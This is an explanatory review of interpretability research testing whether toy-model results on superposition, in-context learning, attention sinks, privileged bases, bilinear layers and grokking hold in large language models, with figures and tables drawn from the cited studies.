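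This solution also needs much smaller weights. To filter out interference, a network needs directions about one unit long, so its squared weights add up to roughly d, the number of features it represents. In the linear solution, they add up to m, the number of dimensions. For the months in two dimensions, the total is about 12 with filtering and 2 in the linear solution. Weight decay therefore favors the circle, especially when m is much smaller than d.

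To test this on real text, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They then trained a network to reconstruct this list from fewer dimensions. With 200 dimensions, related words such as verbs, names and sports terms formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when they added weight decay.

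The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. A linear decoder recovered them almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), even though no two of their directions were at right angles. "December" also helped reconstruct "Christmas", which the network recovered at only a fifth of its proper strength when no other word was present. When "Christmas" appeared in a validation passage, the surrounding words improved its reconstruction 81 percent of the time. The network still needed the ReLU and a negative bias for passages that mentioned related words but not "Christmas".

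The older account was thus incomplete but not wrong. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder, so filtering was still the more common method by number of words. Clusters are also a poor guide to how well a network represents a word, because words that the network reconstructed badly (R² below 0.3) were still near related words.

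Prieto and colleagues found the same shapes with a different text collection and in a two-layer transformer that predicted which words had occurred so far. The transformer's task is closer to language modeling, but it still trains the network to retain a list of words.

Constructive interference is a disadvantage when words appear in unusual combinations. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July". If December normally supplies part of the signal for Christmas, that part is missing here, and July may weaken the signal further.

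### Too few examples

The original experiments used unlimited data, so the network could not memorize particular examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed datasets of T examples. The data had 10,000 features, each active 0.1 percent of the time, and the network had two hidden dimensions.

With a small dataset, the feature directions showed no clear pattern, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples rather than the features. With a large dataset, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the features nor the examples formed an orderly pattern, and over part of this range more data increased the error on new examples.

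Polygons can therefore appear whenever a network has to store items of similar size that seldom overlap, even if those items aren't features. Henighan and colleagues chose their setup to meet these conditions. They gave every example the same length to make memorization easier, and the sparse features made most examples nearly orthogonal.

Adam Jermyn replicated the work and found the same three stages, but at different dataset sizes. His networks began to learn features from about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original authors could explain the difference. In further tests, changing the weight decay did not move this threshold. The threshold depended on how often a feature occurred, and networks learned a feature once it had appeared roughly ten times. When Jermyn repeated a few examples in a large dataset, the network stored those examples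 alongside the general features.

Common features of text appear far more than ten times in a modern training corpus, so a language model should be well past storing only examples. Repeated passages could still take up space in the way Jermyn describes. The closest thing to a realistic test used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Olah found that a few odd-looking images took up almost 100 times as much of a dimension as typical ones, which may mean the network had memorized them. No one has tested whether language models store memorized text this way.

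### Sharing neurons without a shortage

Elhage and colleagues explained polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, as the result of having more features than neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) notes that Lecomte and colleagues found such neurons can appear even when there are enough for every feature, an effect called incidental polysemanticity. Because training starts from random weights, two features may happen to have their strongest connection to the same neuron. If training also favors sparse activations, each feature gradually concentrates on its strongest neuron, so the two can keep sharing that neuron even though others are free.

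Features fairly often end up sharing a neuron by chance alone. If 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five of the 4,950 pairs of features will share a neuron. Making the network larger reduces the number of these collisions but doesn't rule them out.

A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can also produce polysemantic neurons by rotating its feature directions away from the neurons, even if those directions are all at right angles. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* adds that in a language model, a neuron that seems to respond to two concepts, such as a river bank and a savings bank, may be responding only to the word they share.

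### Overlapping directions in language models

A language model's vocabulary shows that some of its directions overlap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has about 18 tokens for each of the 7,168 coordinates in its residual stream. At most 7,168 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the tokens' directions have to overlap, yet the model can tell the tokens apart. For more abstract features, the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which find far more interpretable directions than a model has dimensions. Researchers choose in advance how many directions these tools can learn, so the number found is not a count of the model's features. But Shi and colleagues report that edits along individual directions change models' behavior in some settings.

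Overlap between features does much less harm in a wide model than in the toy model. Two random directions in 7,168 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.31 for neighbors in the pentagon, so a precise arrangement helps a wide model less. Vompa calculates how many dimensions a linear decoder needs when k of a model's m features are active and their directions are random. The number grows in proportion to k log m if the decoder has to work for a typical combination of features, and roughly with k² if it has to work for every combination. Real features are not random directions, however, and some overlap much more than others.

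Overlap also affects the connections between features. The pentagon network only has to connect each feature to itself, but the matrix WᵀW also connects each feature to its neighbors, with a strength of 0.31. Olah and colleagues call these unwanted connections interference weights. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Within a pair, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern in a one-layer language model. The resemblance was closest when the toy networks were not fully trained. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their claims as low-confidence.

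If interference matters in large models, it should cause errors. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tried to predict such errors from the angles between features. One of their tasks combined two facts, as in "birthyear of the author of *1984*". They used only questions for which the model knew both facts separately. They recorded its activations for "author of *1984*" and for "birthyear of George Orwell", subtracted the average activation for similar prompts, and measured the angle between the two results. They made the prediction without running the combined question.

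The models were more likely to answer a question correctly when the representations of its two parts were closer to a right angle. In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855 across groups of questions sorted by interference. Lu and colleagues found similarly strong relationships in OLMo-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, and small transformers they trained on artificial commands. The method also predicted which facts three models would fail to recall in other languages, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may store facts directly in Chinese, so it doesn't need to combine a fact with a language.

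These are correlations, and grouping the questions makes them look stronger than they would for single questions. Nobody changed an angle inside a model to see whether its errors changed. The measure also uses the absolute value of each overlap, so it treats helpful and harmful interference alike, although Prieto and colleagues showed that the difference can matter. The two studies could both be right if overlap helps with familiar combinations and hurts with unusual ones, but Lu and colleagues' results for language models don't test this directly.

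### Circles and clusters in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. They intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models used them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Since Llama-3.1-8B does the addition with decimal periods, it may use the circle of months only to take in the month and produce the answer.

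Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles from how often words occur near each other. Their proof concerns word embeddings, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector. These vectors capture the main patterns in a table with one row and one column per word, whose entries are approximately

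log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would by chance. For two months, the table entry depends mostly on how far apart they are. January and March have about the same value as June and August, so moving every month forward by one leaves the table nearly unchanged. The main patterns in a table with this symmetry are always sines and cosines.

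The theory also predicts the waves' relative sizes. If the entries decline exponentially with distance, the wave with n cycles per year has a variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly they decline. Slow waves are therefore the largest. For σ = 1, the yearly wave has 3.7 times the variance of the half-yearly one, so the months look like a circle when plotted along their two main directions. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

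Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some departures from the shapes were also informative. Gemma processes years digit by digit, and it represented years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, similarly. The word embedding for "May" was out of place because "may" is also a verb. Gemma could use context to distinguish the two meanings, and its representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

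To find out what the circle depends on, the researchers set how often each pair of months occurs together to the level expected by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

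This experiment is good evidence about the cause of the circle in word embeddings. For Gemma, the researchers compared shapes but didn't retrain the model on altered text. Fu and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent, an experiment on numbers with altered training text. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths for musical chords.

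Word statistics can't explain the circles in modular addition, because each pair of numbers appears only once in that task, so no two numbers occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues argue that the circles appear because the network needs the sine and cosine for its calculation. A modular addition network still got 94 percent of sums right when they kept only the sine and cosine directions in its embeddings, but only 3 percent when they removed those directions. A network that judged the relative positions of 1,000 American cities learned a map in the same way. As with Fourier spikes, a circle alone doesn't show whether it reflects the training text or is part of a calculation.

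Language models also place related features near one another. Anthropic researchers saw such clusters in sparse autoencoder features, including those from Claude 3 Sonnet. The original toy model gives no reason to expect this clustering because its features are independent, but the word-based network of Prieto and colleagues reproduces it.

The central claim of *Toy Models of Superposition*, that networks can store more features than they have dimensions, has been confirmed in language models. The claim that networks use a nonlinearity to filter out interference is only partly confirmed, because the direct evidence comes from small autoencoders. Regular polygons are the typical arrangement only because of the toy setup. Prieto and colleagues kept the same autoencoder but replaced the independent features with words from real text, and found clusters and circles instead. Polygons could still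 occur in a language model among small groups of features that are equally common and never appear together, but the studies of months, numbers and clusters have not found any.

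## What changes when softmax or the activation function is replaced?

The toy network in Elhage et al. stored more features than it had dimensions only when it included a ReLU, so a single nonlinearity can determine what a toy model learns. Transformers have another important nonlinearity, the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. Researchers often remove the softmax or replace the activation function to make the network easier to analyze.

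### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studies it with linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples, with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a new input x_q. A new w is drawn for every prompt, so the network can only work out the rule from the examples.

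A standard way to fit such a rule is gradient descent, which starts from a guess for w and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The error is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is (1/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives new weights w′ and a prediction for x_q:

w′ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

w′·x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

An attention head without softmax can compute this prediction exactly. Suppose each token holds an input and its output side by side. The key and query matrices keep only the inputs, so the score for example i is xᵢ·x_q. The value matrix keeps only the output, yᵢ. The head sums the values, weighted by their scores, and the output matrix scales the sum by η/N.

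Take the rule w = (2, −1), with the examples x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2 and x₂ = (0, 1), y₂ = −1. For the new input (1, −1), the right answer is 3. The scores are 1 and −1, so the head computes (η/2)(2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) = 1.5η. A step size of η = 1 gives 1.5, half the right answer, and η = 2 gives 3. One step can give the exact answer here only because the two example inputs have length 1 and are at right angles.

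With softmax, the same scores become weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the head outputs 1.64. For the opposite input, (−1, 1), the head outputs −0.64 instead of −3. The two outputs should differ only in sign, but both are shifted up by 0.5, the average of y₁ and y₂. Subtracting the output of a second head with reversed scores removes this offset, giving 1.64 − (−0.64) = 2.28 for the first input and −2.28 for the second. In training experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head could not match gradient descent, but two heads came much closer, and their unwanted terms canceled almost perfectly.

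The construction also assumes that each input shares a token with its output, although in text they usually arrive in separate tokens. A two-layer network learned to merge neighboring tokens first, much as an induction head does, but training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax. The factor η/N is another limitation, because it depends on the number of examples, N, and fixed weights can be right for only one value of N.

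When these assumptions hold, training finds the construction. The weights of a trained one-layer network matched it after a correction for scale, and averaging the trained and constructed weights left the loss unchanged. The network and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that no other solution does better with one layer of linear attention, which helps explain why training finds this one.

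Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, replacing each x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where X holds all the inputs in the prompt. This shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so a single step size works better for all directions.

The resemblance to gradient descent weakens in transformers closer to the standard design. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on regression did much worse than gradient descent on unfamiliar targets. Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found the same brittleness on polynomials and traced it to the final normalization, which limits how large the output can get, and to attention, which concentrates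 on a few of the examples. The linear toy model has no normalization step and no softmax to concentrate its attention.

### Do pretrained models do it?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks only on regression, while language models learn to predict text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) looked for gradient descent in LLaMA-7B in three ways.

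The first comparison was of weights. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence that LLaMA doesn't implement the construction, because only the products of the matrices affect the computation. Rotating the model's coordinates would also fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

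Another test compared sensitivity to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. But LLaMA's output probabilities varied considerably when eight news-classification examples were put in ten different orders. They varied more than after fine-tuning with SGD or Adam, two versions of gradient descent whose results can depend on order. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but LLaMA could still be using an approximate version that gives some positions more weight.

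Finally, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples and compared its ten most likely next tokens with those it produced when the same examples were in the prompt. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, where the construction would put the learned rule, did not eliminate this difference. But they could not test every subset of weights, and they acknowledge that the universal equivalence they tested may be too strong a hypothesis.

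In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) distinguish two meanings of "gradient descent". In the regression studies, the network fits a small model that exists only in its activations. Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that examples in a prompt change a GPT model's activations much as fine-tuning its own weights would. Deutch and colleagues repeated that comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On a movie-review dataset, the similarity between the two kinds of change to the attention outputs was 0.05 in the trained model and 0.09 in a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the trained model did better than the random one on three of five datasets.

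They also point out a structural obstacle. In a forward pass, a layer receives information only from earlier layers, but its gradient update also depends on later layers. A version of gradient descent that updates each layer separately raised the first similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on average, which is still low.

In-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning also differ in newer models. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and found that the activations differed most in the middle layers. Training Qwen3-4B to reproduce its own in-context activations before ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on a sentiment task with four examples from 65 to 90 percent, compared with 85 percent for prompting. Weight changes can therefore imitate in-context learning, but ordinary fine-tuning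 on a few examples doesn't produce them.

*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) tested which simple classifier three language models resemble when all are given the same examples. The language models' predictions matched those of nearest neighbors, which takes a vote among the most similar examples, slightly more often than those of logistic regression, which relies on gradient descent. This is weaker evidence against the original theory than it seems, because one gradient step from zero also produces a vote weighted by similarity. The larger discrepancy is that the language models had often learned the task before seeing the examples. With ten movie-review examples, the two classifiers reached 72 and 73 percent accuracy, while the language models reached 90 to 93 percent.

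Some theoretical papers argue for a broader equivalence. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) shows that the output of a softmax layer equals the prediction of a linear model trained on transformed inputs. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves that changing the MLP's weights in a block like Gemma's can exactly reproduce the effect of context. But the second result applies to useless context as well as helpful examples, so it can't show that the model is learning by reducing an error.

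The exact match with gradient descent depends on linear attention, so it does not carry over to softmax language models. Even in the toy task, the match no longer holds when one softmax head replaces one linear head. The experiments on pretrained models compared them with fine-tuning or with separate classifiers, so it remains untested whether these models fit some small hidden model in their activations.

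Removing the softmax is no longer only a toy simplification. Some newer hybrid models combine softmax layers with linear-attention layers, which store the text so far in a running matrix, Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values. In the regression construction, this matrix is Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, which is w′ up to the factor η/N. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested the effect of also making real gradient updates while a model reads a document. The updates reduced loss by 5 to 20 percent in softmax models and by less than 1 percent in hybrid models. The paper's explanation is that the running matrix already adapts the hybrid models to the document. That fits the theory, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

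### Why attention heads stare at the first token

In many language models, attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, even when it only marks the beginning of the text. This pattern is called an attention sink. The sink token's value vector is unusually small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, though the token's own residual stream is unusually large.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced all three effects in transformers with one to three layers. Their task uses sequences drawn from a set of 64 characters. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the network instead has to repeat the character before the trigger.

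In a one-layer network, the MLP learned the Shakespeare probabilities and the single attention head learned to copy. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected. On a trigger, the head attended to the character it had to copy. On all other characters, it had no useful information to add, but softmax weights must sum to one, so it put them on the start marker.

Guo and colleagues then worked out how this pattern strengthens itself. Let α be the attention score of the start marker, and suppose M other tokens all have a score of 0. The marker's share of the attention is

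e^α / (e^α + M)

With M = 20, the marker's share of attention is 5 percent at α = 0, 88 percent at α = 5 and 99.3 percent at α = 8. If the marker's value vector is small, raising α reduces the unwanted contributions of the other tokens, so training keeps raising it. The benefit shrinks in proportion to e^(−2α), so α grows roughly as half the logarithm of training time. Training also shrinks the marker's value vector, because a large one would do more harm as the marker gets more attention.

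This account predicts that sinks will disappear if a head can give every token zero weight. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a ReLU, the network still learned the task, and neither the sink nor the small value vector appeared. The very large residual stream had a different cause, since it appeared only in networks with at least three layers and disappeared when Guo and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with plain SGD.

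Similar patterns appear in language models. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 16 was active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. During the training of OLMo-7B, the first token's value vector shrank and its residual stream grew steadily, as in the toy model. The evidence that the attention score grew logarithmically was inconclusive. These observations show that the language models resemble the toy model, but they don't test whether the patterns have the same cause.

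In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues trained language models with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a separate weight between 0 and 1, so the weights don't have to sum to one. No attention sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate near 0 gives the head another way to output almost nothing. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters and tried many versions of the gate. The table shows results for the larger model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

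| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for every coordinate of every head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values before attention | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Does not depend on the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
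| Can only vary between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row is the most informative. The sink nearly disappears when the gate can close, but stays almost intact when the gate can't fall below one half. Softmax alone therefore isn't enough to cause sinks. They appear when a head must distribute its attention and has no other way to contribute nothing. The toy model had the same constraint, so its explanation still holds, but using ReLU is only one of several ways to remove sinks.

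Sinks can evidently form in large models without very large activations, which complicates another part of the toy account. In a three-layer toy network, removing the first layer eliminated both the large residual stream and the sink in the next layer. But when Qiu and colleagues gated the values in their model, the largest activation fell by almost 90 percent, and 29.7 percent of the attention still went to the first token.

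Gating also helped with long texts. After Qiu and colleagues extended the context window of the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 128,000 tokens, the version with the gate scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark and the version without it scored 31.7. They suggest that the ungated model relied on attention sinks to regulate attention, and that the sinks adapted poorly to the longer context.

Released models now include such changes. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), with 80 billion parameters, uses gated attention in one of every four layers and linear attention in the other three. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025), with about 21 and 117 billion parameters, keep ordinary softmax scores but add a learned number b for each head:

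weight i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

When b is much larger than the scores, all the weights are close to zero, so the head no longer needs a token to absorb its attention.

The cause of attention sinks found in the toy study also acts in large models. Experiments that changed only the attention mechanism confirm this in models with up to 15 billion parameters. There is less evidence for Adam's role, because Guo and colleagues replaced the optimizer only in the toy model.

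### Why neurons have preferred axes

An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore changes what a network with ReLU computes, so training can favor features that line up with neurons. In a purely linear network, the next matrix could undo any rotation, so no set of axes would be better than another.

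Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to strengthen this tendency in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They trained language models with a new activation function, SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature on a single neuron keeps about 95 percent of its size. It turns (2, 2, 2, 2), an input of the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so a feature spread evenly over four neurons keeps only 25 percent. This makes it harder for a model to spread features across neurons, as superposition requires.

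In blinded tests, people looked at text that activated a neuron and judged whether they could quickly explain the neuron. The share of neurons they judged explainable rose from 35 to 60 percent, but the gain was smaller in the largest models. Because these models learned from real text, the result is direct evidence that the activation function affects how language models arrange their features.

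However, SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text. To recover the lost performance, Elhage and colleagues added a layer normalization after it, which can enlarge the small, spread-out features again. They found evidence that the models used it this way, so some features were still in superposition but had become harder to see. The count of readable neurons was accurate, but it doesn't show that the rest of the layer had become simpler to the same degree.

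In trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take much larger values than the others. This is surprising because the residual stream has no activation function of its own, and the matrices that read from it and write to it could absorb any rotation, so its coordinates should be interchangeable.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause. Layer normalization was one possibility, because it usually scales each coordinate separately, but the effect remained when they removed that scaling. They also ruled out floating-point rounding errors, and tentatively concluded that the Adam optimizer was responsible.

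Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's size. If the first gradients for two weights are 3 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first weight 30 times as far as the second, but Adam moves both by the same amount. In rotated coordinates where the whole gradient lies along one axis, Adam would move only along that axis. The training path therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, even if the network's computation doesn't. When the researchers inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, Adam's coordinates no longer matched those of the stream, and the unusual coordinates disappeared.

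Guo and colleagues' result with SGD also suggests that Adam plays a role, but they measured a different quantity, the total length of the residual vector, which rotation doesn't change. Adam may cause both effects, but neither experiment shows that the effects are the same.

Here, analyzing the architecture alone led to the wrong prediction for large models because it left out the optimizer. The effect may also change as training methods do. Rotating the coordinates only rotates the updates of Muon, the optimizer DeepSeek-V4 uses for most of its weights. Models trained mainly with Muon should therefore have less pronounced axes in the residual stream, unless the weights that still use AdamW are enough to produce them.

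### Layers that researchers can read from their weights

Instead of making neurons easier to interpret, researchers can choose an activation function that makes individual neurons matter less. A bilinear layer computes two linear signals from its input and multiplies them:

output = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

L, R and D are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two vectors. The SwiGLU layers in production models are similar, but they apply a nonlinear function to one of the two vectors before multiplying. If L and R are equal, the two vectors are the same, so the layer squares each entry, like the squaring networks for modular addition.

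Every output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, so a table of the coefficients describes the layer completely. For example, one layer might have a single neuron that multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂, which gives x₁² − x₂². Another layer might add the outputs of two neurons, one computing x₁² and the other −x₂². The two layers have different neurons but the same coefficients, so they produce the same output for every input. Researchers generally can't use such simple algebra to show from the weights that two ReLU layers are equivalent.

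*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several layers and replaces the softmax in attention with a product of two linear attention patterns. The whole network is then a polynomial, and the paper's method measures how similar two such networks are using only their weights.

One experiment used an image classifier trained to recognize house numbers, then added a backdoor that made it answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the picture. Comparing outputs on clean pictures didn't reveal the backdoor, because the classifier still behaved normally on them, but comparing the polynomials did, and it also showed that the backdoor affected the output for 9.

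Another experiment tracked a single bilinear layer as it learned modular addition. Its accuracy on new sums jumped to 100 percent, but its weights kept changing after that, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. Someone who watched only the accuracy would have thought the network had finished learning much earlier.

The language experiment used a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that bilinear transformers perform about as well as standard ones, so the design isn't limited to toy tasks. But the analysis is exact only because the network is a polynomial. Adding back the softmax or SwiGLU's extra nonlinear function makes it no longer a polynomial, and the guarantee no longer applies. Analyzing bilinear layers therefore doesn't show how today's large models compute. Its value for large models depends on whether developers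 are willing to build them with bilinear layers.

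## Is grokking a product of weight decay and small datasets?

Power and colleagues gave grokking its name after training a small transformer on division modulo 97. They trained it on half of all possible problems and tested it on the rest. Within 1,000 steps the network answered nearly all the training problems correctly. Its accuracy on the test problems barely rose in the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

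This example had no weight decay, although many explanations of the delay rely on it. Power and colleagues switched it off for that run to show how late generalization can begin. In their other experiments, networks with weight decay needed less than half as much training data as networks trained with most other methods. The delay is more closely tied to small datasets, since it was typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed any generalization.

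### The cheaper solution

A network can fit its training data by memorizing the examples or by learning the general rule. Each memorized example adds to the sum of the network's squared weights, while the rule needs the same sum for any number of examples. If each memorized example added one unit and the rule needed 3,000 units in total, the rule would need a smaller sum for any dataset of more than 3,000 examples. Gradient descent finds the memorized solution first because it is easier to reach. Weight decay then slowly moves the network toward the rule, which fits the training data equally well with smaller weights.

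Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues derived two predictions from this account and confirmed both in experiments. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when trained further on too small a dataset. The other is "semi-grokking", in which the memorizing and generalizing solutions are about equally efficient and the network generalizes late and only partly.

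Nanda and colleagues could track this competition inside their network because they knew which five frequencies it ended up using for modular addition. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the visible jump. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies from the logits, so it measures how well the network does by memorization alone. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain.

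| Phase | Steps | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation the training loss hardly changes, but the network comes to depend on the waves for answers it had previously memorized. Test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution. Researchers can calculate the measures only after training has finished, because they need the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. In five runs, memorization always ended at around 1,400 steps, but the later phases came at different times.

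Without weight decay, their network never generalized, and its excluded loss did not rise, so it apparently never formed the circuit. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Their network therefore needed some form of regularization, but not weight decay in particular. They normally stopped training after 40,000 steps, while the network in the original example trained for 25 times as many.

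### How much data leaves a gap

Nanda and colleagues also varied the amount of data. The table shows what happened with one-layer transformers on addition modulo p.

| p | Training pairs | Share of all pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 1,300 to 2,600 | 10 to 20% | No generalization in 40,000 steps |
| 113 | 3,800 to 6,400 | 30 to 50% | Grokking |
| 113 | 7,700 or more | 60% or more | Immediate generalization |
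| 53 | 840 | 30% | Grokking, but only with five times the usual weight decay |
| 401 | 8,000 to 16,000 | 5 to 10% | No generalization |
| 401 | 32,000 or more | 20 to 30% | Immediate generalization |

Grokking occurs when there is enough training data for the model to generalize eventually, but too little for it to generalize immediately. For p = 401, none of the tested amounts of data fell in this range. Within the range, the delay grows quickly as the amount of data approaches the minimum needed to generalize. On a task of combining permutations, Power and colleagues found that removing each percentage point of data between 30 and 25 percent lengthened the time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Removing all five points therefore makes training take five to eight times as long.

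In the most relevant test for language models, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition, using new examples at every step. Training and test loss fell together because the network almost never saw the same problem twice. The loss still fell sharply several times as the network learned the different digits of the answer. When they limited the training data to 700 examples, the network grokked. Two other tasks gave the same result with 512 examples. Sudden improvement can therefore occur with unlimited data, but the long gap between training and test performance depends on repeating a limited set of examples.

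### Large weights and lazy training

A third influence is the size of the initial weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that networks generalize best when the overall size of their weights is within a certain range. Above that range, they can fit the training data almost anywhere, so the training loss gives them little reason to move. Weight decay then has to bring them back. If w₀ is the starting size, w_c the size at which the network generalizes, and γ the fraction by which the weights shrink per step, this takes about

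ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ steps

Weights that start at twice the right size take about 690 steps to shrink to it at 0.1 percent per step, and about 6,900 at 0.01 percent. Likewise, the modular addition transformer's time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over a roughly hundredfold range.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking where it doesn't normally occur. A network that recognizes handwritten digits grokked when they gave it 1,000 training images instead of 60,000 and enlarged its initial weights. They also trained a network to classify movie reviews, using 1,000 examples and initial weights six times the usual size. It fitted the examples within 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000 steps. The jump was less sharp than in arithmetic. They also nearly eliminated grokking in the modular addition transformer by holding its weights at 80 percent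 of their usual initial size.

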